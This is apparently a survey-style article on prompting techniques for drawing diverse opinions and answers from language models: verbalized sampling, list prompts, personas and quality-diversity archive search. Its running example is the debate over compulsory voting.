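Zhang and colleagues tested verbalized sampling on poems, stories, jokes, simulated conversations, short-answer questions, dice rolls and writing practice math problems. They used models such as GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. In creative writing, the mean embedding distance between answers was 1.6 to 2.1 times as large with verbalized sampling as with independent single answers. They also measured variety on the poem task at different stages of post-training for one open model, Tulu 3 70B. The base model scored 45.4%. After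 preference training, the model scored 10.8% with single-answer prompts and about 30% with verbalized sampling, or two thirds of the base model's score.

Human raters saw smaller gains. For each kind of writing, 30 people judged 90 pairs of texts on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | Independent answers | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
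| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The plain list accounts for nearly all of the improvement on jokes but little of it on poems and stories, where verbalized sampling adds about 0.3 points. The table can't show why, because each method has only 30 pairs and each kind of writing was tested with a different model.

The extra variety sometimes lowered quality. A judge model's scores for GPT-4.1's poems fell from 68.6 to 63.7 out of 100, while its scores for Claude 4 Sonnet's barely changed (61.4 and 61.1). Asking for five poems with probabilities, then for five more in the same conversation, raised both models' scores to just under 70.

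None of these tasks involved giving opinions on a contested question. The closest was a simulation of real conversations in which one person urged another to donate to a children's charity, with the model playing the person being asked. Zhang and colleagues measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of simulated and real donations, averaged over nine models. The gap was 0.39 when the model wrote one reply at each turn, 0.29 when a program picked from a plain list of candidate replies, and 0.20 with the best form of verbalized sampling.

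### Do the stated probabilities help?

That best form ignored the probabilities. The model decided how many candidate replies to write, and the program picked one at random. When the program instead weighted five candidates by their stated probabilities, the gap was 0.25. The two versions also differed in the number of candidates, so the weighting may not explain the whole difference, but the comparison suggests that much of the benefit comes from writing several candidates. The results on short-answer questions also suggest this, since adding probabilities to a list raised coverage only from 64% to 67%.

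Liu, Xu and colleagues compared the two methods directly in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026). They used two prompts, one requesting a list of all possible answers and the other requesting the same list with a probability for each answer. Their score, diversity coverage, is the total quality of the distinct answers in a set, divided by the highest total a set of that size could reach. On questions with a fixed list of correct answers, it is the share of correct answers found.

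| Model and type of question | Plain request for all answers | Same request with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, fixed answers (up to 1,000 collected) | 96.5% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o, fixed answers (up to 1,000 collected) | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| Llama 8B, open-ended (up to 200 collected) | 26.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o, open-ended (up to 200 collected) | 24.8% | 19.6% |

The prompts nearly tie in the first two rows, which cover questions such as naming the days of the week. A thousand responses to a question like that will include nearly every possible answer under any prompt. The open-ended questions, which ask for things like jokes and book titles, are a better guide to contested questions. The plain list did better on the open-ended questions with both models, and by a wide margin with GPT-4o.

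Liu and colleagues also tried a version closer to the original verbalized sampling prompt, with the instructions in the system prompt, a standing message that comes before the user's question. Asking for probabilities there helped slightly, raising Llama from 24.6% to 25.5% and GPT-4o from 16.9% to 17.5%. But GPT-4o did far better, at 24.8%, when the plain request followed the question. For that model, the placement and wording of the request mattered more than whether it asked for probabilities.

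Given these results, a plain list is the sensible default, and asking for probabilities is an extra that may help with some models. The results don't flatly contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, who measured embedding distance in creative writing and mostly asked for five answers at a time. The probability threshold also lets users adjust variety within the prompt, somewhat as they would with temperature. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, lowering the threshold made the answers more varied.

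### Opinions and values

*How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?* (Hayati, Lee and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to find out how many opinions a model can produce, using statements about social norms and argumentative texts. Because people form opinions from their values, the prompt asked the model to base each stance on criteria, the considerations that decide it. On compulsory voting, one answer might be based on personal liberty and another on equal influence for the poor. Two answers on the same side can then count as different viewpoints if their criteria differ.

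Hayati and colleagues then asked for more opinions step by step until the model stopped producing new ones. It gave more distinct opinions on more subjective statements. One model's range of opinions roughly matched that of two people. Most of the model's opinions were close to ones that people gave, but its recall, meaning how much of the human range it covered, was slightly lower than people's. Hayati and colleagues did not compare the opinions with the full range found in the real world, so matching two people is a modest standard. Current models may behave differently from those of 2024.

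In a larger study, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind verbalized sampling, tested whether answers written together represent people's values better than independent ones. They first surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday chatbot requests and chose among four answers to each. Two answers leaned towards opposite values, one was balanced, and one was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B.

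The main analysis used two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. Someone who mentions a loss, for instance, might prefer comfort that affirms their faith or advice that leaves religion out. The second runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress personal autonomy. In every country, substantial numbers of people fell into each of the four combinations of values. The team then gave 21 models the same requests in English at a temperature of 1. The models' answers were almost always secular and self-expressive, and their range covered only 41% of people's preference scores.

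To widen the range, the team asked a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", without saying which values. A judge model then checked whether each set of four contained at least one answer of a given kind.

| Value | Four independent answers | Four answers written together |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% of sets | 60% of sets |
| Survival | 30% of sets | 53% of sets |

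Independent sampling would need many more answers to reach the same rates. If four answers include a traditional one 15% of the time, it would take at least 23 independent answers to include one 60% of the time. For survival values, it would take at least nine to reach 53%.

Writing the answers together also improved training. Models fine-tuned on independently sampled answers barely learned to favor a chosen value, winning about half of their comparisons with the original model. Models fine-tuned on answers written together won around 70% to 90%. Four answers written at once by one model were better training data than independent answers from 21 models. The team later used this method to build *Community Alignment*, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons made by 3,603 people.

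The new prompt both asked for four answers together and mentioned diverse values, so the experiment doesn't show how much asking for four answers would achieve on its own. The judge model was right about 80% to 91% of the time on answers whose values were known. Even with the better prompt, 40% of the sets had no traditional answer, although the survey shows that many people want one.

*DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) compares how many different algorithms appear in models' answers to programming problems with how many appear in correct human solutions. Independent answers from the best of 24 models reached 31% of the human variety. The best of several strategies, including higher temperatures, verbalized sampling and iterative prompting, reached about 70%. A single model with a suitable prompt again did better than a pool of independent answers from all the models.

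### How lists go wrong

Longer lists contain weaker answers. Liu and colleagues measured this by taking real requests from chatbot users and collecting 50 answers to each with three prompts. The figures below are for a model picked at random for each request, with quality scored from 1 to 10.

| Prompt | Distinct answers out of 50 | Average quality | Diversity coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give one answer | 13.7 | 4.9 | 9.9% |
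| Give two different answers | 18.3 | 4.5 | 13.2% |
| List all possible answers | 27.8 | 3.7 | 18.1% |

Asking for a list doubled the number of distinct answers but lowered their average quality by a quarter. The answers also got shorter. On a second set of questions, the average length fell by about two thirds between the first prompt and the last. Within a list, quality declined and became more uneven toward the end. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that quality dropped when they asked for too many answers at once, so they asked for poems and stories five at a time and short answers 20 at a time.

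Thin items are a serious drawback for contested questions. "Compulsory at the first election only, to form the habit" states a position without arguing for it, and a reader who has never met the idea will probably dismiss it. A user can avoid this by first asking for one line per position and then, in a separate prompt, for a full defense of each.

Lists also stop early and repeat one another. Liu and colleagues asked several recent models for every answer they could think of. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.4 answers per reply, Claude Sonnet 4.6 7.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6.7. To collect 50 answers, they had to make the request about seven times, and only 24 to 27 of the 50 were distinct. Separate lists are sampled independently, just as separate answers are, so the most likely answers appear in both.

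Asking for each new batch of answers in the same conversation as the earlier ones reduces this repetition. In Zhang and colleagues' short-answer test, this raised the coverage of verbalized sampling from 67% to 71%. With Claude 4 Sonnet, coverage rose from 61% to 80%. But *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* (Luo, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods designed to vary a small set of answers start producing repeats long before a user on a long search has seen enough to decide.

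Asking for a fixed number of answers can also cause repetition. If a model can express only four stances on voting and is asked for ten, it may fill the other six places by rewording earlier items or adding positions that nobody holds. The list has ten items either way, so its length is a poor measure of its coverage. Asking the model to "list every position you can, and stop when you would have to repeat one" removes the incentive to pad, but it may also make the model stop too soon.

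A separate problem with verbalized sampling is that the stated probabilities may not match how often the model gives each answer. In the test with A and B, GPT-4o correctly wrote 0.70 and 0.30 but chose A every time. Verbalized sampling depends on this mismatch, because accurate figures for a collapsed model would assign almost all the probability to one answer.

The figures also don't reliably match how common each view is among people. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to state how Americans had answered 100 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys. The stated distributions missed the real ones by 0.22 on average, much less than the 0.46 from polling the model under 100 different personas. But with an error of 0.22, a model could state that voters split 72, 20, 5 and 3 per cent over the four stances when the real split was 50, 30, 15 and 5. An evenly divided electorate would then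 appear to have a large majority for voluntary voting. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) also cites earlier evidence that language models are poorly calibrated when they state numbers.

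## Persona and demographic prompts

A persona prompt tells the model whose perspective to answer from, with an instruction such as "You are a nurse. Respond from that perspective." To get variety, a user puts the same question to the model under many personas and pools the answers, whereas a list prompt requests many answers from one speaker.

This can work because, in the training data, text by or about nurses differs from text by or about shop owners, so naming an occupation makes some arguments more likely and others less so. The table uses made-up probabilities to show how this might look for the question about compulsory voting.

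| Stance | No persona | Shop owner | Union organizer | Poll worker | Civics teacher | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting should stay voluntary | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Compulsory, for fuller turnout | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Compulsory attendance, blank ballot allowed | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Compulsory at the first election only | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

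One answer from each of the four personas covers 2.3 stances on average, compared with 1.4 for four answers without a persona. If every persona were as likely to give each stance as the model is without a persona, the four answers would cover no more stances on average than four repeats of the plain question. A rare stance stays rare unless somebody thinks of a persona likely to give it, such as the civics teacher for the first-election rule.

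### How much detail a persona needs

Persona prompts range from just an occupation to a full biography. Yao ran the most thorough comparison, which described the same 20 people at four levels of detail and also tested the models with no persona. Seven models, without step-by-step reasoning, answered 100 questions that real chatbot users had asked about subjects such as religion, gender and economic systems.

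The personas answered in three formats. In single calls, each persona gave one answer. In interviews, each persona gave an answer and then answered the follow-up question "What else do you think about this topic?" twice. In group discussions, five personas talked for three rounds and could read each other's responses. The figures below are mean pairwise distances between the opinions in the answers, averaged over the six models tested in every condition.

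| Level | What it adds, for one of the 20 people | Single calls | Interviews | Group discussions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | Only "You are a helpful assistant" | 0.603 | 0.655 | 0.642 |
| Occupation | Elementary school teacher | 0.667 | 0.726 | 0.709 |
| Basic | Sarah Johnson, 34, a Black woman living in Atlanta | 0.664 | 0.709 | 0.697 |
| Profile | Education, income, marriage, religion, party | 0.667 | 0.713 | 0.696 |
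| Biography | About 150 words on family, career, faith and worries | 0.684 | 0.730 | 0.717 |

In single calls, a one-sentence prompt giving only an occupation raised the distance by 11%, compared with 14% for the biography. Adding a profile with a name, age, race, gender and home town made almost no difference overall. It lowered the distance in three of the seven models, raised it in two and had no clear effect in the other two. The biography raised the distance somewhat more than the occupation alone in five models, but less in GPT-5.4-mini.

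Yao suggests that an occupation leads the model to draw on a wide range of text, while a set of demographic details pushes it toward a stereotype. The experiment can't confirm this because the basic level added several details at once.

A small test with human raters also found no benefit from extra detail. Raters compared pairs of answers from the same model to the same question and picked the one with the broader range of viewpoints. They chose the answer from the occupation-only persona in 38% of judgments and the one from the persona with basic details in 29%. When the other persona had a biography, they preferred the occupation-only answer by 44% to 27%. Both gaps could be chance. The raters also judged the range of viewpoints within single answers, whereas the main purpose of personas is to make answers differ from one another.

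Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, reached a similar result with creative-writing requests. They took 100 detailed personas from a public collection and cut each one down to its first clause. For example, "a PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers" became "a PR manager". The short personas produced text about as varied as the long ones did. With DeepSeek-V3, a file-compression program shrank the answers by a factor of 2.36 without personas, 2.30 with short ones and 2.27 with long ones. (Repetitive text shrinks more, so lower is more varied.)

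Most of their measures count repeated words and phrases, so this is weak evidence about viewpoints. On their one measure of similarity in meaning, neither kind of persona increased variety. They also found that answers under short and long personas were more alike when the request was longer, presumably because a detailed request leaves little for a persona to affect.

### How large the gain is

Mean distance rises more slowly as variety grows, which is partly why the increase was only 14%. If any two opinions were either identical or completely dissimilar, a mean distance of 0.603 would correspond to 2.5 equally common kinds of opinion, and 0.684 to 3.2. Yao's cluster counts, which compare equal numbers of opinions, show a larger effect. In single calls, they were 46% higher with biographies and 42% higher with occupations alone than without a persona.

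Personas also made the answers shorter. A set of 20 answers contained 338 separate opinions on average without personas, and about 205 with occupation personas. The set with occupation personas still had 18% more clusters in total, so a reader would find more kinds of opinion in less text.

Some new clusters contain a familiar viewpoint with a new example. Asked without a persona why some men are uncomfortable with assertive women, DeepSeek answered that boys learn early to be protectors and providers. With the teacher's biography, it mentioned men raised with traditional ideas about gender, and girls whose classmates call them bossy for speaking up. The classroom example is new, but both answers attribute the discomfort to upbringing. Such changes of setting increase the distance between embeddings, so part of the measured gain probably comes from new examples.

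Yao also tried four simple changes with the persona-free prompt. The most effective was assigning each call one of five personalities, such as "analytical, cautious", which raised the mean distance by 0.025, compared with 0.064 for assigning an occupation. The other three each raised it by less than 0.01: adding "Please consider diverse perspectives when responding", raising the temperature, and telling the model that respondents vary in age, race, income and politics.

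The table also shows that a simple follow-up question increases variety without any persona. Asking "What else do you think about this topic?" twice raised the distance from 0.603 to 0.655, about four fifths of the gain from an occupation. This is close to iterative prompting, since the model sees its earlier answers. Combining the follow-up questions with occupations raised the distance to 0.726, 20% above the original 0.603.

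Yao did not test list prompting or archive search. The instruction to consider diverse perspectives is not equivalent to a list prompt, because each call still produces one answer without access to the others. The 2.5-fold advantage therefore does not show whether 20 occupations would outperform a list of 20 positions.

### More personas and different conversations

Going from 5 to 20 personas barely changed the mean distance, which measures how far apart opinions are rather than how many there are. To measure coverage, Yao split the 20 biographies at random into four groups of five. Depending on the model, 59% to 82% of the opinion clusters from one group had no close match in another. The figure was about 30% between two random halves of DeepSeek's answers without personas. Yao concludes that users should add personas before enriching the ones they have.

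The advice is sensible, but these percentages make the evidence for it look stronger than it is. Each group of five produced only about 50 opinions, while the halves behind the 30% figure had about 160 each, and small sets more often fail to overlap by chance. On a second measure, based on how much the Vendi score rises when two sets are pooled, new personas added about as much variety as extra detail did.

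Conversation format also affected which opinions appeared. With the same five biographies, about 79% of the clusters from single calls or group discussions had no close match in the other format. Small sets inflate this figure too, but without personas, where the sets were larger, it was still about 54%, well above 30%. Pooling answers from both formats should cover more opinions than using either one alone.

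Biographies raised the cluster count by 46% in single calls but by only 15% in discussions, apparently because personas that read one another's answers drift toward a shared account. About 40% of contributions to the discussions contained phrases of acknowledgment, compared with 1.5% of single answers.

Telling the personas to disagree did not increase the mean distance between their opinions. In another test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Yao gave the personas different instructions for the second and third rounds. The mean distance was 0.723 with a neutral instruction and 0.690 with an instruction to seek agreement. An instruction to bring out disagreements produced two thirds more opinions, but their mean distance was 0.716. Asking each persona for a position nobody had yet expressed gave the lowest distance, 0.680. Yao's explanation is that rebuttals keep to the framing of the point they answer,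 and that requests for something new mostly yield added conditions and caveats.

### Choosing the personas

Users who want original answers may choose famously original people as personas. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) compared such personas with ordinary ones in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*. They asked 99 people and GPT-4o for fitness product ideas, ten per session, one at a time. GPT-4o ran 99 sessions in each of three conditions: without a persona, as a noted fitness entrepreneur, or as someone drawn at random from a large public collection. The random personas included a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding.

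Deng and colleagues had a language model classify each idea by the area of fitness it served, the psychological need it met and the form of the product. They avoided embeddings because the similarity scores depend on phrasing. Two people's nearly identical suggestions to eat more fruit scored only 0.37, while a model's descriptions of a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71. The table counts distinct combinations of area, need and form.

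| Source of ideas | Combinations in all 99 sessions | Combinations among ten first ideas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no persona | 89 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o, fitness entrepreneurs | 164 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 208 | 9.5 |
| People | 208 | 9.0 |

With ordinary personas, the model matched people. Deng and colleagues argue that a persona cues the model to draw on a particular region of its knowledge, so the real person's creativity doesn't matter. Well-known entrepreneurs make poor cues because texts often mention them together, which places them in neighboring regions.

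The same persona cue narrows the range of ideas within a session. A model prompted as a birdwatcher may start with an idea unlike those from other sessions, but its next nine may all involve birds. Each further idea added about 1.02 new categories without a persona, the same as for people, but only 0.88 with an ordinary persona.

A form of list prompting counteracts this. The model writes ten short titles at once, revises them to be bolder and more different from one another, and only then expands them. In sets of 83 sessions, this procedure raised the number of combinations from 85 to 152 without personas. With ordinary personas, the number reached 240, compared with 196 for people. The two methods complement each other because personas increase variety between sessions, while the list increases it within each session. The procedure added less to the effect of personas when the model had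 to give its ideas one at a time.

Newer models may need personas more. Deng and colleagues counted 8.7 separate categories among ten first ideas from GPT-4o without a persona, but 4.2 with GPT-5.6 Sol, where the lowest possible number is 3. Ordinary personas still led overall with that model, but by a smaller margin, and the two kinds of persona no longer differed clearly on first ideas. These findings about product ideas may not apply to opinions, because an occupation that suggests an unusual gadget may have no bearing on whether voting should be compulsory.

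A user can also choose personas as a set. Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, computed an embedding for each persona in a large pool and compared two rules for picking five. The coverage rule picks five so that as many of the pool as possible lie close to at least one of them. The dispersion rule picks the five whose closest pair is as far apart as possible. In symbols, it chooses the set S that maximizes

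min d(p, q), over all pairs of different personas p and q in S

where d is the distance between two personas. The coverage rule favors typical people, and the dispersion rule favors outliers. With the radius that defined "close" held fixed, the coverage set represented 90% of the pool, a random set 59% and the dispersion set 0.5%.

The dispersion set nevertheless led to more varied answers. Switching from the coverage rule to the dispersion rule raised the average distance between answers in all six matched comparisons on each of two tasks. One task asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, and the other used open-ended requests from chatbot users. Moon and colleagues conclude that the personas that best represent a population do not necessarily draw out the widest range of ideas.

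Using personas at all matters more than choosing them carefully. On the chatbot requests, five random personas raised the Vendi score from 1.39 to 2.17. The dispersion rule raised it further, and personas that a program had evolved to be unlike the pool reached 2.81. Spread-out personas were only loosely linked to spread-out answers, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.55 on the two tasks, and the 0.40 correlation could be due to chance.

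Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, made several versions of a prompt with linguistic and cultural cues from different countries, then combined the answers. With GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models, this produced more variety than a high temperature or persona prompts. The method suits a question like compulsory voting, which is settled practice in Brazil and Australia. A prompt in Portuguese might bring up arguments from people who have lived with the rule, which Yao's English prompts and American personas would be less likely to do.

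### Do demographic prompts flatten people?

Many personas describe a race, gender or disability. In *Large Language Models that Replace Human Participants Can Harmfully Misportray and Flatten Identity Groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) argue that models given such personas produce caricatures. Writers seldom state their own identity, so a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from sighted writers. A model told to speak as a blind person may therefore repeat what sighted people imagine. Training also favors likely text, which pulls answers toward those of the group's most typical member and hides disagreement within the group. The researchers found both problems in four models, using studies with 3,200 participants and 16 demographic identities.

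In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) found similar patterns in five open models. They asked for self-descriptions from personas in 15 combinations of gender and race or ethnicity, then looked for words that were unusually common in one group's texts. Black women personas used "strength" and "resilience" unusually often, and Middle Eastern men used "faith" and "hospitality". Descriptions by nonbinary personas focused on gender and varied least in meaning. Those by Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas also varied less than others. Some Hispanic personas answered in Spanish, even though all prompts were in English.

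Lutz and colleagues tested nine prompt formats, combining three ways of assigning the role with three ways of conveying identity. They assigned the role by addressing the model directly, asking it to think of a person, or presenting a short interview in which the person states their gender and race. They conveyed identity by describing "a Hispanic woman", filling in labeled categories, or naming "Ms. Garcia". Interviews and names produced the fewest stereotyped words in all five models, and usually more variety in meaning.

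Names introduce their own errors. The models took some surnames common among Black Americans to be French, and one persona became a history enthusiast from Paris. Names also did little to improve accuracy on survey questions. The most accurate model's answers were an average distance of 0.14 from real groups' answers in most formats. The distance fell to 0.12 when an interview stated the person's identity outright, but stayed at 0.14 when the interview used a name. Random answers had a distance of 0.25.

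Someone who only wants coverage can argue that personas needn't portray people accurately. A debater can use a good argument for compulsory voting whether or not a real union organizer would have put it that way. Deng and colleagues' account of personas as cues and the success of Moon and colleagues' unrepresentative sets both support this view. Yao's results support it further, because occupations alone gave most of the variety, without any mention of race or gender.

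The reply is weaker where flattening removes viewpoints. If a demographic persona gives the same stance 95% of the time, ten runs have only a 40% chance of showing any other stance, and disagreements within the group mostly disappear. If no other persona is likely to express the missing views, the whole set lacks them.

Stereotypes can also lead a model to give the wrong reasons for a position, which matters because a viewpoint includes its main reason. A model speaking as a blind voter might support compulsory voting so that disabled people are heard. Actual blind voters might be more concerned that a fine for not voting would punish people who can't reach a polling place or mark a ballot unaided. A coverage count would include the first argument as a new viewpoint but wouldn't show that the second was missing. Removing the persona labels before anyone reads the answers keeps readers from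 taking them as evidence of what blind people think, but the second argument would still be missing.

It is less clear how often this happens with opinions, because stereotyped self-descriptions don't reliably predict inaccurate views. In Lutz and colleagues' survey test, the best model matched the real group's answers more closely for Hispanic personas than for White personas, although its Hispanic self-descriptions were more stereotyped. Matching multiple-choice answers doesn't show whether the reasons behind them are right.

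### Matching a population

A researcher who wants personas to stand in for voters needs answers in the right proportions, not just a wide range of them. The earlier results from Jang and colleagues showed that polling GPT-4o under 100 personas matched Americans' real answers less closely than asking the model to state the distribution.

*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with personas built from real survey respondents. The researchers used four surveys from the United States and Germany, each with 1,528 to 5,246 respondents. For each question they wanted to predict, they chose five other facts or opinions the survey had recorded about every respondent. A model then answered once for each respondent, and the researchers compared the distribution of its answers with the real one.

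The study tested six open models on 20 questions per survey, half with the most varied human answers and half with the least. On average, models given personas came closer to the real distribution of human answers than the same models without them, and they did best on the questions that divided people most. Without personas, the models did best on the questions that divided people least, because a model that keeps giving the majority answer is nearly right when almost everyone agrees but far off when people are split.

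The choice of facts mattered most on the divisive questions. Fröhling and colleagues got better results by picking the facts that best predicted people's answers in the survey data than by asking a language model which facts were important. The models' selections also varied from run to run. Llama 3.3 70B was the most consistent of the six, yet the fact it selected most often appeared in only 58% of its runs.

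This approach requires an existing survey of the population. The respondents supply both the mix of people and the links between their opinions, and a user can't get either by inventing 20 personas.

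## How an archive-based search works

In an archive-based search, a program measures every answer, files it under the kind of viewpoint it expresses, and keeps only the best answer of each kind. It then uses the stored answers to generate new ones. This process checks whether each new answer takes a new position or improves on an old one. Iterative prompting shows the model its earlier answers but does not include this check.

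Most such programs follow MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). It comes from engineering, where a designer may want the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight. The user supplies a measure of quality, such as speed, and a set of descriptors, which are measured features used to sort the designs, such as height and weight. Dividing each descriptor into a few ranges or categories produces a grid of cells, and each cell stores at most one design, called an "elite".

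With answers in place of robots, the algorithm looks like this:

```
archive = empty grid
for round = 1 to N:
    if round <= G:
        new = a fresh answer to the question
    else:
        parent = a random stored answer
        new = a variation of parent
    cell  = descriptors(new)
    score = quality(new)
    if archive[cell] is empty or score > archive[cell].score:
        archive[cell] = (new, score)
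return archive
```

The model writes the first G answers from the question alone. After that, every answer is a variation on one the program has stored. The loop can stop after a fixed number of rounds, when the budget runs out, or when enough cells are full.

### A worked run

For the question "Should voting be compulsory?", one descriptor could be the stance (for, mixed or against) and another could be the main basis of the argument (rights, consequences or fairness). That makes nine cells. The table tracks five answers with made-up quality scores between 0 and 1.

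| New answer | Cell | Quality | Result | QD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full turnout would make politicians court the poor and the young | For, consequences | 0.80 | Enters an empty cell | 0.80 |
| A right to vote includes a right to abstain | Against, rights | 0.60 | Enters an empty cell | 1.40 |
| Full turnout would stop parties from ignoring whole districts | For, consequences | 0.70 | Loses to the stored 0.80 | 1.40 |
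| A fine for staying home punishes a political choice | Against, rights | 0.75 | Replaces the stored 0.60 | 1.55 |
| Compulsion is acceptable only if everyone can reach a polling place equally easily | Mixed, fairness | 0.50 | Enters an empty cell | 2.05 |

Three of the nine cells are now full. The QD score, which adds up the quality of the stored answers, can't fall during a run because the program only fills an empty cell or raises the score in a full one.

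The program keeps the last answer even though it scored lower than the one thrown away two rounds earlier. A program that kept only the three highest-scoring answers would have those that scored 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70. Two of those support compulsory voting because of its consequences, and the mixed position would be gone.

An empty cell can mean either that no such answer exists or that the search has failed to find it, as Mouret and Clune point out. Physics may, for example, rule out a robot of a certain height and weight. Here the cell for fairness arguments against compulsory voting is empty, but a good candidate is easy to think of, since a flat fine burdens the poor more than the rich, so the user can search that cell next.

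### How language models fill each role

A simulator can measure a robot's speed and height, but judging a text's stance and quality requires reading it. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* uses language models to do this and to write new answers. Its method, QDAIF, has two main versions, one for short texts such as opinions about eating vegetables and one for poems.

| Part of the loop | Opinions | Poems |
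|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Three handwritten opinions: positive, neutral and negative | One three-line poem |
| Variation | A model continues a series of three stored opinions | GPT-4 rewrites one stored poem |
| Quality | Probability that a judge model answers "yes" rather than "no" | Rating from 1 to 10 |
| Descriptors | Probability of "positive" rather than "negative" | One of five genres and one of five tones |
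| Cells | 20, of uneven width | 25 |
| Rounds | 2,000 | 200 |

Few-shot variation relies on a model's tendency to continue a pattern. The prompt contains three stored opinions, each under the same heading, and the model writes a fourth. The new text resembles the examples without copying them and can combine elements of all three. Rewriting suits chat models, which follow instructions. GPT-4 receives one stored poem and an instruction to write another poem inspired by it in a different genre and tone. For the voting question, the instruction could be to take a different position or to base the argument on a different reason.

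To score an opinion, the program asks the judge model a yes-or-no question about it and reads the probabilities of the two possible replies. The score amounts to

quality = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

so a judge that gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2 produces a score of 0.75. The position on the scale from negative to positive comes from the same calculation with those two words. Such probabilities make finer distinctions than whole-number ratings, but several leading commercial models no longer reveal them. Ratings and labels work with any model. They also produce many ties, and the poetry version settles each tie by a coin toss between the new poem and the stored one.

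A judge's probabilities are often close to 0 or 1. Two opinions of quite different strength might get 0.96 and 0.995, and both would land in the last of 20 equal-width cells. QDAIF therefore used seven cells below 0.05, seven above 0.95 and six in between. With equal widths, most opinions had piled up at the ends and the middle had stayed empty, while the uneven cells filled more evenly. On stories that ran from horror to romance, the same uneven boundaries did worse than equal ones, because the judge's probabilities changed more steadily with genre, so a user has to look at a judge's scores before setting the boundaries.

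Uneven boundaries can also fill an archive without adding viewpoints. On a scale from opposing compulsory voting to supporting it, 14 of the 20 cells would hold answers whose side the judge was at least 95% sure of. Seven firm defenses of voluntary voting and seven of compulsory voting would count as 70% coverage, even if all seven answers on each side gave the same reason.

Labels avoid this problem because each one names a different kind of answer. But the poetry prompt asked for the closest genre on a list, so even free verse was labeled a haiku or a hymn. On the voting grid, an argument from religious duty would have to go under rights, consequences or fairness, where it might be discarded in favor of an unrelated argument. Adding an "other" label would keep at least one such answer in the archive.

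A search can also compute descriptors from embeddings, without a judge. One variant of QDAIF positioned each text by whether its embedding was closer to that of a phrase describing a positive opinion or to that of a phrase describing a negative one. It measured quality as the text's similarity to the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". The highest-scoring texts closely resembled that phrase, so they were poor opinion pieces.

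The handwritten opinions that started the search already covered both sides and the middle, so the search began with some of the variety it was supposed to find. QDAIF can also start from texts that the model writes on its own, but human raters rated those results lower on average.

### What selection from the archive adds

When a user repeats the same prompt, the dominant stance on voting keeps its 90% share however many times they ask. In an archive search, the prompt changes with the parent. The program picks parents evenly from the filled cells, so after the worked run, the mixed answer would be the parent in a third of rounds, even though the model seldom gives a mixed answer to the plain question.

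Rewriting stored answers can therefore make rarer ones easier to find. Suppose each of the four stances on voting has its own cell and the archive holds all of them except compulsory voting at the first election only. The plain question produces that stance 1% of the time. Rewriting the blank-ballot answer might produce it 20% of the time, since both are compromises, while rewriting either of the other two might produce it 1% of the time. The chance per round is then (0.20 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 3, or about 7%, so finding the missing stance takes about 14 answers on average instead of 100.

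Mouret and Clune give the example of a map on which most random designs land near the center. Random sampling would hardly ever reach a corner, but an archive can gradually collect designs closer to it. When they traced the ancestry of small neural networks in one of their archives, they found that most parents came from the same region of the map as their offspring, but lineages often passed through many regions.

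Cells also keep answers of one kind from competing with answers of another. For comparison, *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* ran a search without cells, which kept the 100 highest-scoring opinions in a single pool and built new ones from those. Around round 500, the sampled texts included some that favored vegetables and some that expressed reservations. Three samples from the end of the run all expressed dislike, though the quality score depended only on whether a text was on topic. Once one side has a slight lead in such a pool, it supplies more of the examples, and the model then writes more opinions like them.

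A program can use more of the archive than one or three parents. In *Large Language Models as In-context AI Generators for Quality-Diversity*, Lim, Flageat and Cully (2024) put many stored solutions into the prompt, each with its score and descriptors. They placed the examples closest to an empty cell last, then asked the model to continue the list with a solution for that cell and a score about 20% above the best one shown. They tested this on numerical problems such as controlling a robot arm, where a solution is a row of numbers. For opinions, the equivalent would be to show the model the filled cells of the voting grid and ask for a strong answer for a named empty cell.

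According to Mouret and Clune, MAP-Elites is pointless when a user can move directly to any chosen cell, because the user could then work through every cell in turn. Engineers usually can't do this because they don't know in advance which blueprint will produce a tall, light robot, but a user of a language model can ask for an argument against compulsory voting on grounds of fairness. Targeted prompting makes one such request per cell, so the voting grid would take nine prompts and no search.

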